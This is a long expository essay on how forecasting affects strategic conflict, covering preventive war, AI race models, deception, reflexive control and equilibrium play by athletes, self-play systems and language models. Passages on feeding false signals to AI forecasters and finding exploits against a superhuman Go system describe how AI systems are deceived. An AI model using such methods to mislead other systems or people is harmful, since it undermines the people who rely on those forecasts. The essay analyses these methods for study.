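Agreement about who would win doesn't prevent war if one side can't be trusted to keep a bargain. Fearon called this a *commitment problem* and used it to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A war this year would settle who gets both years' income, and a war in either year would cost each side 10. Both know that A would have a 30% chance of winning this year and an 80% chance next year.

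If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus the cost of 10, which is 130. If it waits, A will offer it only 10 next year, because that is all B could expect from fighting then. Even if A gives B the whole 100 this year, B's total is 110, so B attacks. Both would be better off if B got 70 each year, because B would end up with 140 and A with 60, compared with the 130 and 50 they can expect from war. But once A is strong, nothing will make it keep giving B 70.

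Better forecasting causes the war in this example. If B wrongly believed that A's chance would stay at 30%, B would expect 60 next year and would accept 70 now. B attacks because it correctly foresees its own decline. As Fearon stressed, fear of the peace it will have to accept later is enough to make B attack, even if it doesn't fear a later attack by A.

This could be a common cause of war. Fearon quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that can't be divided are commitment problems too. As a remedy, Fearon suggested that the rising state give up some of the sources of its new strength, since that may do it less harm than being attacked.

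A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B are rivals for a prize worth 100, and A has a 65% chance of winning a war if it attacks first but only a 40% chance if B does. If war costs each side 10, A needs at least 55 to make a surprise attack unattractive, and B needs at least 50. Those shares add up to 105, so no split satisfies both, even though they agree on the odds. Fearon doubted that advantages this large often cause wars by themselves, but even smaller ones narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

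*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, applied similar reasoning to a state that has fallen behind in AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, the trailing state does better to wait than to attack. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the trailing state has more reason to try to cripple its rival's AI program before that happens. A more accurate forecast of the leader's progress would reassure the trailing state in the first case and alarm it in the second.

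### When one side knows more, or both know too much

The argument that better forecasts make war less likely is strongest when both sides' forecasts improve together. If only one side's improve, that side may see a chance to win. Pruet and colleagues noted that a state with poor information may strike first out of fear, but that good information can also make a state confident enough to start a war it expects to win. In 1904, for example, Japan had a better forecast than Russia and attacked.

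Nuclear forces are an extreme case, because each side's safety depends partly on the other not knowing where its weapons are. If AI helped one state track its rival's missile submarines, it could forecast their positions better, but the rival would have to fear losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz thought that tracking and striking enough submarines or mobile missiles would remain difficult for reasons unrelated to AI, such as limits on batteries and underwater communication. If he is right, the danger is some way off, though a state that feared such a breakthrough might act before it happened.

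Even information that everybody shares can do harm. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race to build powerful AI in which knowing more makes a disaster more likely. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster; otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get less.

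The table shows two versions of this race, each with two teams. In the first, each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and a safe win by the other team is worth nothing. In the second, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and a safe win by the other team is worth half as much as one's own.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, first race | Chance of disaster, second race |
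|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about either side's capability have reason to be careful, because cutting safety would improve their odds too little to be worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by cutting safety, and stronger teams cut theirs in response. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety just enough to stop the other team from trying to overtake it. In the first race, the chance of disaster is 90% when the lead is 0.1 and zero when the lead is 1 or more.

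In the first race, the danger rises with each thing the teams learn, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described. In the second, the danger comes from teams learning their own strength, and it falls if they also learn their rival's.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied this difference in a follow-up model that also varied how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities usually makes races safer on average. Rivals that discover a wide gap between them can compete less fiercely, and this usually outweighs the added danger to rivals that discover they are almost level.

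## The view that each side will manipulate the other's forecasts

The teams in these race models learn only true things about each other. Real governments can influence what their rivals learn, and the more a rival relies on its forecasts, the more a government can gain by tampering with them. People who take this view therefore expect advances in prediction to prompt efforts to undo them. A government can make a rival's forecasts less accurate, or steer them by supplying evidence for the forecast it wants the rival to make. It can also leave the forecasts accurate and exploit the rival's habit of acting on them.

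Suppose a general staff has studied past crises with a neighbor, 10% of which ended in an attack. The neighbor moved bridging trucks to the border before 80% of the attacks, but in only 5% of the crises that ended peacefully. The chance of attack is then 64% if the trucks appear and about 2% if they don't.

A neighbor that knows this pattern can spoil the forecast by moving the trucks in half of all crises, whatever it intends to do. The chance of attack is then 10% whether or not the trucks move. The neighbor can also steer the staff by keeping the trucks in place when it plans to attack, so that the staff's forecast is 2% just before the invasion.

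Steering stops working once the staff discovers it, because the absence of trucks will no longer reassure them. Spoiling can still work after it is discovered, because even if the staff knows that the neighbor moves its trucks at random, they can't tell from the trucks whether an attack is coming.

### Fog-of-war machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argued in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes prediction easier, and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgment about what matters on which prediction depends. In war, the data are often poor and the judgments unclear.

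Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), considered how an enemy would respond. AI does best at tasks with plentiful data and settled goals, such as logistics. An enemy's tactics are harder to forecast than an army's demand for fuel, because the enemy may change them to make the forecast wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected a clever enemy to invent tactics absent from a system's training data, pursue aims nobody anticipated, or corrupt the data. In the example of the trucks, more records of past crises would only make the staff more confident of a pattern the neighbor has stopped following.

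Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected enemies to target the judgment of the people who use the forecasts, for instance by spreading disinformation that divides allies. They thought AI might make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators think it will make them faster. They presented this part of their argument as speculation.

Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) makes the related argument that AI will add to the "fog of war" (commanders' uncertainty about what is happening) as well as reduce it. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains why Geist doubts that more sensors will let anyone see the whole battlefield. Some of the data will be wrong, and some will be enemy disinformation. To decide what to ignore, analysts need a theory of which sources to trust, and they can't get that theory from the same doubtful data.

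Geist's other reason is that each new report has to be checked against all the others, and the work can grow faster than computing power. If 30 reports might each be true or false, there are about a billion possible combinations, and ten more reports multiply that number by about a thousand. Lin cautioned that this limit applies to the hardest cases. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer is often good enough. But an enemy has a reason to create hard cases, and approximations depend on assumptions that an enemy can try to violate.

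In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines," automated systems that plan deceptions. They pointed to a technique in which one AI system generates fakes while another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. This technique, which produces photographs of imaginary people, could also produce radar or radio traces of imaginary weapons, or readings that make no sense to people or machines. A government might even make its genuine signals look fake so that its rival discards them.

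Geist and Blumenthal thought the hiding side would have the advantage, because it knows its own forces and can study how they look to others. Lin noted that the hiding side can also test its countermeasures in advance, while an attacker has to plan without knowing what they are. Air forces countered radar by jamming it and flying low, and missile builders countered missile defenses with multiple warheads and decoys.

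The effect of deception on peace depends on what it hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with writers who fear that AI will make a disarming first strike possible. If deception keeps submarines and mobile missiles hard to find, each side can still retaliate, and deterrence holds. Deception would also preserve states' confidence that they can retaliate, which, according to Horowitz, makes them less likely to use AI in dangerous ways.

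But Geist and Blumenthal also predicted "a more jittery world," because fog makes reassurance harder. In the last section, a peaceful state proved its intentions by scrapping the tanks and bridging equipment it would need for an invasion. That won't reassure a rival that suspects the scrapped tanks were dummies and the real ones are in a warehouse.

The earlier stag hunt shows how spoiled forecasts can either alarm or calm a state. With those payoffs, a state should arm if it thinks the chance that its rival will arm is above one in three. Suppose good intelligence would produce a forecast of 10% half the time and 60% the other half, so the state would arm half the time. If the rival spoils the intelligence, the best forecast is always 35%, and the state always arms. If the two forecasts were 10% and 40% instead, the spoiled forecast would be 25%, and the state would never arm, even when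 its rival was going to.

### Reflexive control

Soviet researchers began working on a theory of steering a rival's decisions in the early 1960s. Thomas (2004) traced its development in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* and quoted the psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre, who described *reflexive control* as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions to another." The rival chooses freely, but for reasons the other side has supplied. "Reflexive" here refers to each side's reflection on the other's thinking, so reflexive control is different from a reflexive prediction, though it often works by producing one.

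Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, described Lefebvre's notation for these nested thoughts. T stands for the actual situation, and each letter after it adds a person who is picturing whatever comes before. Suppose commander A puts real tanks in the north and dummy tanks in the south to mislead commander B:

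- T is the situation itself, with A's tanks in the north.
- Tb is B's picture of the situation. If the dummies work, B thinks the tanks are in the south.
- Tba is A's picture of B's picture. A thinks that B expects an attack in the south.
- Tbab is B's picture of A's picture of B's picture.

If B's scouts discover the dummies, Tb becomes accurate. B can keep shelling the dummies so that A doesn't notice the change. B now knows that A thinks B expects an attack in the south, and can secretly reinforce the north while the shelling misleads A in turn.

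A controller can also try to influence a rival's goals or its doctrine, meaning its usual way of turning goals into decisions. The Soviet general M. D. Ionov, whose work Thomas summarized, suggested publishing a distorted doctrine to mislead the enemy about one's methods. He also recommended actions that leave the enemy less time to think.

The theory ranks opponents by how far their reasoning goes. A side that ignores its rival's thinking has rank zero. A side that assumes its rival has rank zero, and plans accordingly, has rank one, and so on. Soviet and Russian theorists expected the side with the higher rank to have the advantage.

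The chase between Holmes and Moriarty shows why a higher rank of reasoning isn't always better. Holmes escapes by leaving the train before Dover while Moriarty races straight there. If Holmes had thought one step further, he would have stayed on the train and died. Knowing exactly how far a rival's reasoning goes helps, but a rival can hide that as well.

The evidence that reflexive control works consists largely of stories. Thomas told one about October 1993, when opponents of Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. The police let protesters overrun one of their communications posts, and the authorities then broadcast a staged conversation between two senior officers about storming the building. Within minutes, the leaders of the occupation came out and told the crowd to capture a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. In another of Thomas's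 examples, the Soviet Union paraded fake missiles before foreign attachés to exaggerate its strength and lead Western scientists into fruitless research.

Even if these accounts are accurate, they don't show how much the deception contributed. The leaders of a besieged parliament might have sent the large crowd outside to the television station anyway. People are also more likely to recount deceptions that seemed to work than ones nobody noticed, so a collection of successes can't show how often the method succeeds.

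Another problem is that people can blame almost any bad decision on a rival's manipulation afterward. In the 1980s Lefebvre, by then living in the United States, told Chotikul that American society had a rank of zero and Soviet society a rank of one. But according to Thomas, some Russians later decided that the United States had used reflexive control to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending to match President Reagan's missile defense program. A government that was simply afraid would probably have overspent too.

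*The Algebra of Cosmic Intelligence* (2022), a study of Lefebvre's thought, concludes that the conflicts he studied proved too complex for behavioral modeling and forecasting. His notation is still useful for describing who knows what in a deception, but a commander can't use it to find out what the rival believes.

Deception itself has a better record. In 1944, British planners helped convince German commanders that the Allied invasion of France would come at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. The false plan was easy to believe because the Pas-de-Calais offered the shortest crossing from England.

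### Deceiving machines

In 1995, Colonel S. Leonenko, another theorist Thomas discussed, considered how computers would affect reflexive control. He thought a computer might expose a deception by checking data quickly, but might also be easier to fool because it lacks human intuition.

According to an article in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026), generative AI can imitate people's messages and appearance and produce false signals for other machines to analyze. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, discusses how AI, drones and commercial sensors affect military deception.

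Material can deceive a machine without looking convincing to a person. This matters most when an AI system condenses thousands of signals into a single forecast, because the officials who read the forecast may never see the signals. Someone with a copy of the system can also test deceptions on it in private, which is much harder to do with a rival's human analysts. But a system that combines many independent sources may be hard to fool, because a deceiver has to make all the fakes agree.

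### The paradox of omniscience

A rival can also exploit a forecast that is perfectly accurate. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience and illustrated it with the game of chicken. In his version, each driver gets 3 if both yield and 1 if neither does. If only one yields, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 4.

Suppose Row can foresee Column's choice and always makes the best reply to it. If Column yields, Row drives on, and Column gets 2. If Column drives on, Row yields, and Column gets 4. Column therefore drives on, and Row gets only 2 despite foreseeing this perfectly.

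This works only if Column knows about Row's foresight. Otherwise, driving on risks a collision, and Column might well yield. Brams's numbers rank the outcomes from best to worst, but treating them as ordinary payoffs lets us compare three cases. In the first two, Column yields half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium.

| Row's foresight | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
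| None | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Perfect, and secret | 3 | 3 |
| Perfect, and known to Column | 2 | 4 |

Secret foresight helps both drivers because it prevents collisions. Once Column knows about it, Row would be better off without it.

A government that can read its rival's secret orders therefore has an extra reason to hide this ability. A rival that found out could change its codes, or it could order its forces to stand firm and rely on the government to read the order and back down.

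Row is vulnerable because Column expects it to act on its forecast. If Row could convince Column that it would keep driving no matter what it foresaw, Column would yield. Brams also looked for a way out in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, which considers new rules that allow further moves and countermoves after the first choices.

A commenter in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion, summed up the paradox as "if you play Chicken with God, then God loses." The commenter added that the problem also arises for someone who is merely very good at making predictions. Brams and Kilgour (2017) studied imperfect predictors in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*. Their predictor is right with some probability above one half and acts on the prediction, while the rival knows the predictor's accuracy but not the prediction.

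With the payoffs above, suppose Row predicts Column's move correctly 60% of the time. If Column drives on, Row yields in 60% of cases, and Column averages 2.8. If Column yields, it averages 2.4. By the same calculation, Column does better by driving on whenever Row's accuracy is above 50%.

But if a collision were worth −15 to Column instead of 1, driving on would be Column's better choice only if Row's forecasts were right more than 90% of the time. In a nuclear crisis, where a mistake would be far worse, a government would need enormous confidence in its rival's intelligence service to exploit it this way.

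### When manipulation pays

Deception takes effort that an army could use for fighting. Geist and Blumenthal noted that commanders have often hesitated to rely on it for this reason, and because a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

Matching pennies can show when a feint is worth staging. An attacker gains 1 if the defender guards the wrong pass and loses 1 if the defender guards the right one, so choosing at random is worth 0 on average. Suppose the attacker can stage a feint at the eastern pass and then attack through the western one, but staging the feint reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1. The attacker gains 0.9 if the defender believes the feint and guards the eastern pass, and loses 1.1 if the defender recognizes it and guards the western pass. The feint is therefore worth staging only if it has more than a 55% chance of working. If the defender ignores the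 feint and chooses a pass at random, the attacker loses 0.1 on average.

Spoiling and steering still make the most sense in this game, because the attacker gains only when the defender guesses wrong. The attacker cannot exploit a defender's known foresight. A defender who can foresee the attacker's choice wins whichever pass the attacker picks, so the attacker's only protection is to become harder to predict.

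In the stag hunt, a state that prefers peace wants its rival to read it correctly. Suppose the rival can predict the state's choice with a known accuracy and makes the best reply to its prediction. With the earlier payoffs, the state does better by holding back than by arming if the rival is right more than 60% of the time. Spoiling the rival's forecasts could push their accuracy below that level and make holding back too risky. False reassurance doesn't help either, because a state that has persuaded its rival to hold back gets 3 if it arms and 4 if it holds back too. Only a government with a strong enough preference for arming would benefit from the lie, but rivals can't rule out that they face one, so they may doubt honest reassurance as well.

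Chicken is the only one of the three games in which a player can exploit a rival's known foresight by standing firm. A driver who would really yield can also gain by steering the rival's forecast, if it can appear determined not to yield, and by spoiling any forecast that would reveal the bluff. A driver who really will stand firm benefits from an accurate forecast and loses by spoiling it. But a rival that has learned to expect bluffs may drive on against someone who isn't bluffing, and the two will then crash.

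Nuclear rivals are often in more than one of these situations at once. A state wants its rival to predict correctly that it would retaliate, since deterrence depends on that forecast, but it doesn't want its rival to be able to predict where its weapons are, such as its submarines. If the rival has often caught it faking information about where its weapons are, the rival may be slower to believe what it says about retaliation.

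## Whether players who predict each other reach equilibrium in practice

The views described so far differ first on whether rivals who predict each other ever reach equilibrium. Games offer the clearest test because researchers can record every choice and compare them with the equilibrium.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random, and so to average about 50, should name 33. A player who expects everyone else to name 33 should name 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 15, 10 and on toward 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0.

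In what economists call *level-k reasoning*, k is the number of steps a player takes. A level-0 player picks a number at random or picks one that stands out. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. The number a player picks depends on both their level and where the reasoning starts. In an example from *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), a level-2 player starts from 60, expects everyone to reply with 40, and names two thirds of 40.

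In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with four groups of 15 to 18 people. Each group played four rounds for a prize of about $13 a round, and after every round the players saw all the numbers on a blackboard. The table shows the median choice in each group.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| **Group 2** | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
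| **Group 3** | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| **Group 4** | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

Nobody named 0 in the first round. Almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth reflected three or more steps. The best number to name was about 25, so a game theorist who named 0 would have lost, as would a player who took four steps and named 10. Players do best in this game by reasoning only one step further than the others, whereas Soviet theorists of reflexive control expected the side that reasons further to have the advantage.

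The players' numbers fell toward equilibrium mainly because each round gave them a lower starting point, not because they learned to think further ahead. When Nagel counted each player's steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps was the most common depth in every round. About three quarters of the players' adjustments fit a simple rule: people who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower the next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher.

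The slope rule for response functions explains which way the guesses move. If everyone names two thirds of the last average, the slope is 2/3, so the average shrinks toward 0. Nagel also ran a version in which the winning number was the one closest to four thirds of the average. Everyone naming 0 is still an equilibrium of that game, but the slope there is 4/3, so any average above 0 leads to a higher one in the next round, until the average reaches 100, the other equilibrium. By the fourth round, 68% of players named 100.

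### Hiding and seeking

Players of the guessing game can approach the equilibrium step by step. In matching pennies, each further step of reasoning only reverses the last choice, and people new to such games do worse. In the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and colleagues ran experiments in which one person hid a treasure in one of four boxes and another had one guess to find it. The boxes were in a row, labeled A, B, A and A. In equilibrium, both players would choose each box a quarter of the time, but in the experiments both favored the third box. Seekers favored it even more than hiders did, so they found the treasure more often than they would in equilibrium.

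Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal attraction*, explained this with level-k reasoning. They assumed that level-0 players are drawn to boxes that stand out because they have the odd label or are at an end. The third box stands out least, so a level-1 hider uses it. A level-2 seeker expects this and looks there.

But the level-k explanation depends on knowing which boxes stand out. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured this in four experiments and found that the model no longer explained people's choices under any of the measurements. Shaun Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had already objected that no single starting point could account for choices both in hide-and-seek and in other games with the same labels. Crawford (2018) addressed their objection in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*.

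A level-k model can fit past choices well and still predict later ones poorly. An intelligence service that wants to stay one step ahead of a rival has the same difficulty, because it has to know both how many steps of reasoning the rival takes and where that reasoning starts.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have had years to learn not to be predictable. A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. Researchers can't see the guess or work out the exact equilibrium odds, but they can still test for equilibrium by checking whether serves to each side win equally often. If serves to one side won more often, the server should serve there more until the receiver adjusted and the advantage disappeared.

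Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, recorded about 3,000 first serves from videotapes of ten major matches. They divided each match into four games, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. Overall, servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. The difference between left and right serves was statistically significant in only one of the 40 games, while chance alone would produce about two. In that game, Pete Sampras won 61% of points serving left to Andre Agassi and 85% serving right.

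The servers failed a second test, of whether their choices were random from one point to the next. In one part of the 1982 Wimbledon final, Jimmy Connors switched the side he served to 48 times in 78 serves, while random choices in the same proportions would have produced about 38 switches on average. As a group, the servers switched too often, as people usually do when they try to be random.

Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to an earlier laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Ten of the 50 players won significantly more often with one kind of card than with the other, four times as many as expected by chance, and 15 failed the test of randomness. The professionals came much closer to equilibrium on both tests.

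Penalty kicks in soccer suit the theory even better. The ball takes about 0.3 seconds to reach the goal, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side when the kicker does. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) recorded which way each player went in 1,417 televised penalties. Kickers almost always scored when the goalkeeper guessed wrong, and scored more than 60% of the time when the goalkeeper guessed right. Individual players did about equally well on either side, and their choices didn't depend on what they or their opponents had done before.

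Statistical tests of whether tennis players reach equilibrium can miss real mistakes. Walker and Wooders simulated receivers who guessed left half the time when they should have done so two thirds of the time, and the combined test on all 40 games failed to detect the mistake in 42% of cases. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, later studied a larger sample of nearly half a million serves. They found that men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions and women's somewhat less so. Higher-ranked players were closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones.

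Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reached the opposite conclusion for most of the top players they studied. They included serves aimed at the receiver's body and allowed a serve's chance of success to depend on the score and on where the last two first serves had gone. They also looked at who won each service game, because small advantages on each point add up. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games instead of 50%. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing better serve directions.

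That last figure assumes that Djokovic wouldn't notice the server's strategy. Anderson and colleagues advised players against that strategy because it never randomizes, so a receiver would eventually learn it. They also found mixed strategies that would improve servers' results and be harder to detect. The servers acted sensibly on their forecasts of which serves would work, and their main fault was that some of those forecasts were wrong.

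The two sets of results are compatible if professionals play close to equilibrium without reaching it. Foster and Young's proof that rational players can fail to learn to predict each other relied on players who respond to even the smallest difference in payoff. Athletes don't respond to such small differences, so they can keep mixing their choices even when one option is slightly better. But Anderson and colleagues cite strong evidence against equilibrium play in baseball pitching and in some American football decisions.

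### Averages that settle while the moves do not

Players' choices can have the same frequencies as in equilibrium even when the players are not in equilibrium. Suppose both players in matching pennies repeat a choice that won and change one that lost. If both start with heads, Row wins and Column switches to tails. Column then wins, so Row switches to tails and wins the next round. Column switches back to heads and wins, and then Row switches back to heads, which restarts the cycle. Each player shows heads half the time, and all four combinations are equally common, as in equilibrium. But a player who noticed the other's rule could win every round.

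In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed that learning can also be chaotic. They simulated two players of rock-paper-scissors, each of whom gradually became more likely to choose moves that had scored well. When a tie gave one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, some starting points led the players' odds of choosing each move to keep changing without ever repeating. Two runs that began almost identically diverged, so an observer who made a tiny error in measuring the starting odds couldn't forecast later odds far ahead, even knowing exactly how both players learned.

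The players' average play can still match the equilibrium. In matching pennies, a learner of this kind in Row's position shifts toward heads while Column is showing heads more than half the time, and away from heads while Column is showing it less. If Row's odds keep returning to the same value, these shifts must cancel out, so Column must show heads half the time on average. With three moves, the same reasoning gives one third each.

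This partly reconciles the first two views. Morgenstern was right that each side's learning can keep making the other's forecasts wrong, but an analyst who forecasts only long-run frequencies may still be accurate.

### Machines that learn by self-play

AI systems can play far more games than any athlete. In *self-play*, a system plays against copies of itself and shifts toward choices that lead to wins. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) warn that this can produce cycles and chaos when players have hidden information. They addressed this by matching the setting that controls the size of each change in strategy to a second setting that discourages extreme strategies. They set both high early in training and reduced them later, so the system learned quickly at first and then settled.

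Ataraxos, a system that uses the method, was tested on Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer knew that the system wouldn't adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned a bonus for each win.

Other games show the same pattern. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017 with larger bets than top players were using at the time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a system to play an online strategy game, using four processors for a week. It beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

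Beating people doesn't prove that a strategy is close to equilibrium, since people may be too weak to exploit it. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues gave stronger evidence for a simple form of two-player poker by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win against their program. The amount was so small that a lifetime of play wouldn't reliably reveal it. Nobody can make this calculation for a game as large as Stratego. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in a Go system stronger than any human. The new program beat that system in almost every game, using a strategy that ordinary Go players could beat.

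### Games with several equilibria

Self-play works so well in these games partly because one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and a strategy from one equilibrium still earns that payoff against a strategy from another. A system can therefore train only against itself and then play an unfamiliar opponent.

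When players have some interests in common, a program trained only with copies of itself can reach an equilibrium that fails with other players. A car trained this way might learn to drive on the left, which is an equilibrium, and then crash in a country where people drive on the right. The same problem arises on a larger scale in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and betray them. Meta's CICERO, which played Diplomacy at a high human level in 2022, combined self-play with records of human games, which its designers used to keep its forecasts and its own moves close to what people do.

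People who play each other repeatedly can also settle at a bad equilibrium. In 1990, John Van Huyck and colleagues studied a game like a stag hunt with many hunters. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone earned the most if they all chose 7, but high effort was wasted if anybody chose a low level. In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest effort soon fell to 1 and stayed there. When people played in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7. Nagel describes a related experiment by Gerard Cachon and Colin Camerer, in which people adjusted toward the group's median effort, so the median stayed where it was instead of rising to the best level.

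### Language models in simple games

Language models are much worse at mixing than systems built for a particular game. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on versions of matching pennies with unequal prizes. The models chose the same action nearly every time, and their choice depended on the size of their own prize and the order of the options in the prompt.

In this game, it is a mistake for players to respond to a change in their own prize. Suppose Row gains 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while all other payoffs stay the same. In equilibrium, Row still shows heads half the time, because Row's odds depend on Column's payoffs. Column now shows heads only a third of the time. If Row shows heads more often to win the larger prize, Column can win more than half the time by showing tails.

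Models that know the right odds may still not follow them. When *Do Language Models Mix?* gave models the odds to use, they usually just picked the more likely action. When they could see their past choices, they alternated or filled quotas. A tool that draws random numbers largely fixed this, but many models still chose the wrong odds. By contrast, the models tested in *Failure to Mix* (2025) could work out the correct strategy and failed only to carry it out. But when the researchers described nearly the same game differently, the models resorted to guessing what the other player thought they would think, and their choices became erratic.

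Some of these failures are easy to reduce. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) had a model write out a random string and derive its move from it, which made the model harder to beat over 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomized more when told this was the equilibrium, but stopped when they faced weaker opponents they could exploit, which is sensible as long as the opponent really is weak.

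In guessing games, models tend to err in the other direction, by reasoning too far. In 2025, Iuliia Alekseenko, Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues repeated classic versions of the game with several language models, most of which named lower numbers than people had. Lower numbers can lose against ordinary people, just as 0 would have lost in Nagel's first round. With only two players, 0 can't lose because the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, but none of the models consistently chose it.

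People also seem to expect deeper reasoning from language models than from each other. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that people chose 0 more often when playing against language models than against other people.

A player can predict its partner's move and still fail to act on the prediction. In an experiment by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4, a model from 2023, played a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places. When its partner alternated between the two places, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite, although it could predict the partner's next move when asked. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before each choice.

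### From games to crises

The evidence favors the equilibrium view when the same players meet many times, see the results quickly and have opposed interests. Parts of a rivalry between states fit this description. Submarine crews often face the forces that hunt them, hackers often face the people defending a network, and each side gains when the other guesses wrong. In these contests, an analyst could reasonably use equilibrium odds as a first forecast and then look for habits like the tennis players' frequent switching.

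Governments get far less practice at major crises than tennis players get at serving. The servers in Walker and Wooders' sample averaged about 75 first serves from each side of the court in a single match, while two governments may have only a few serious crises in decades, with different leaders and weapons each time. Nagel's first round is a closer comparison, and the equilibrium predicted it poorly. Governments also get worse feedback. A server knows within seconds who won the point, but a government that backs down never finds out whether its rival would have fought.

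The two sides in a crisis also share an interest in avoiding war, so their situation is usually closer to a stag hunt or chicken than to a penalty kick. Even if they met often enough to learn what to expect of each other, they could end up like Van Huyck's large groups, in which everyone correctly expected the worst of the others.

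## Whether forecasts of attack or rearmament have brought about what they foretold

A government that receives a warning of attack usually acts on it, so nobody learns what would have happened if it had done nothing. The political scientist Michael Handel called one result the paradox of the self-negating prophecy. An intelligence service warns of an attack, the government mobilizes, and the enemy sees this and calls off the attack, so the service seems to have raised a false alarm. A warning can also provoke an attack that the enemy hadn't planned, and then the service seems to have been right.

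In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing for war, and Israel raised its readiness even though its head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought an attack unlikely. No attack came, which seemed to prove Zeira right. The alert may have deterred Egypt, but President Anwar Sadat later claimed he had never meant to attack in May and had been deceiving the Israelis. Zeira was still giving reassuring forecasts in October, shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked.

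Suppose a service warns of attack in 100 crises, and the rival intends to attack in 60 of them. The government's precautions deter 40 of those attacks but provoke 10 that the rival had not intended, so attacks follow 30 of the warnings. Judged by whether an attack followed, the service seems to have been wrong 70% of the time, although it read the rival's intentions correctly in 60 cases. Its warnings also helped cause 10 of the 30 attacks that seem to confirm them. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objected to sorting warnings into successes and failures. In this example, the sorting misclassifies half the warnings, counting the 40 deterred attacks as failures and the 10 provoked attacks as successes.

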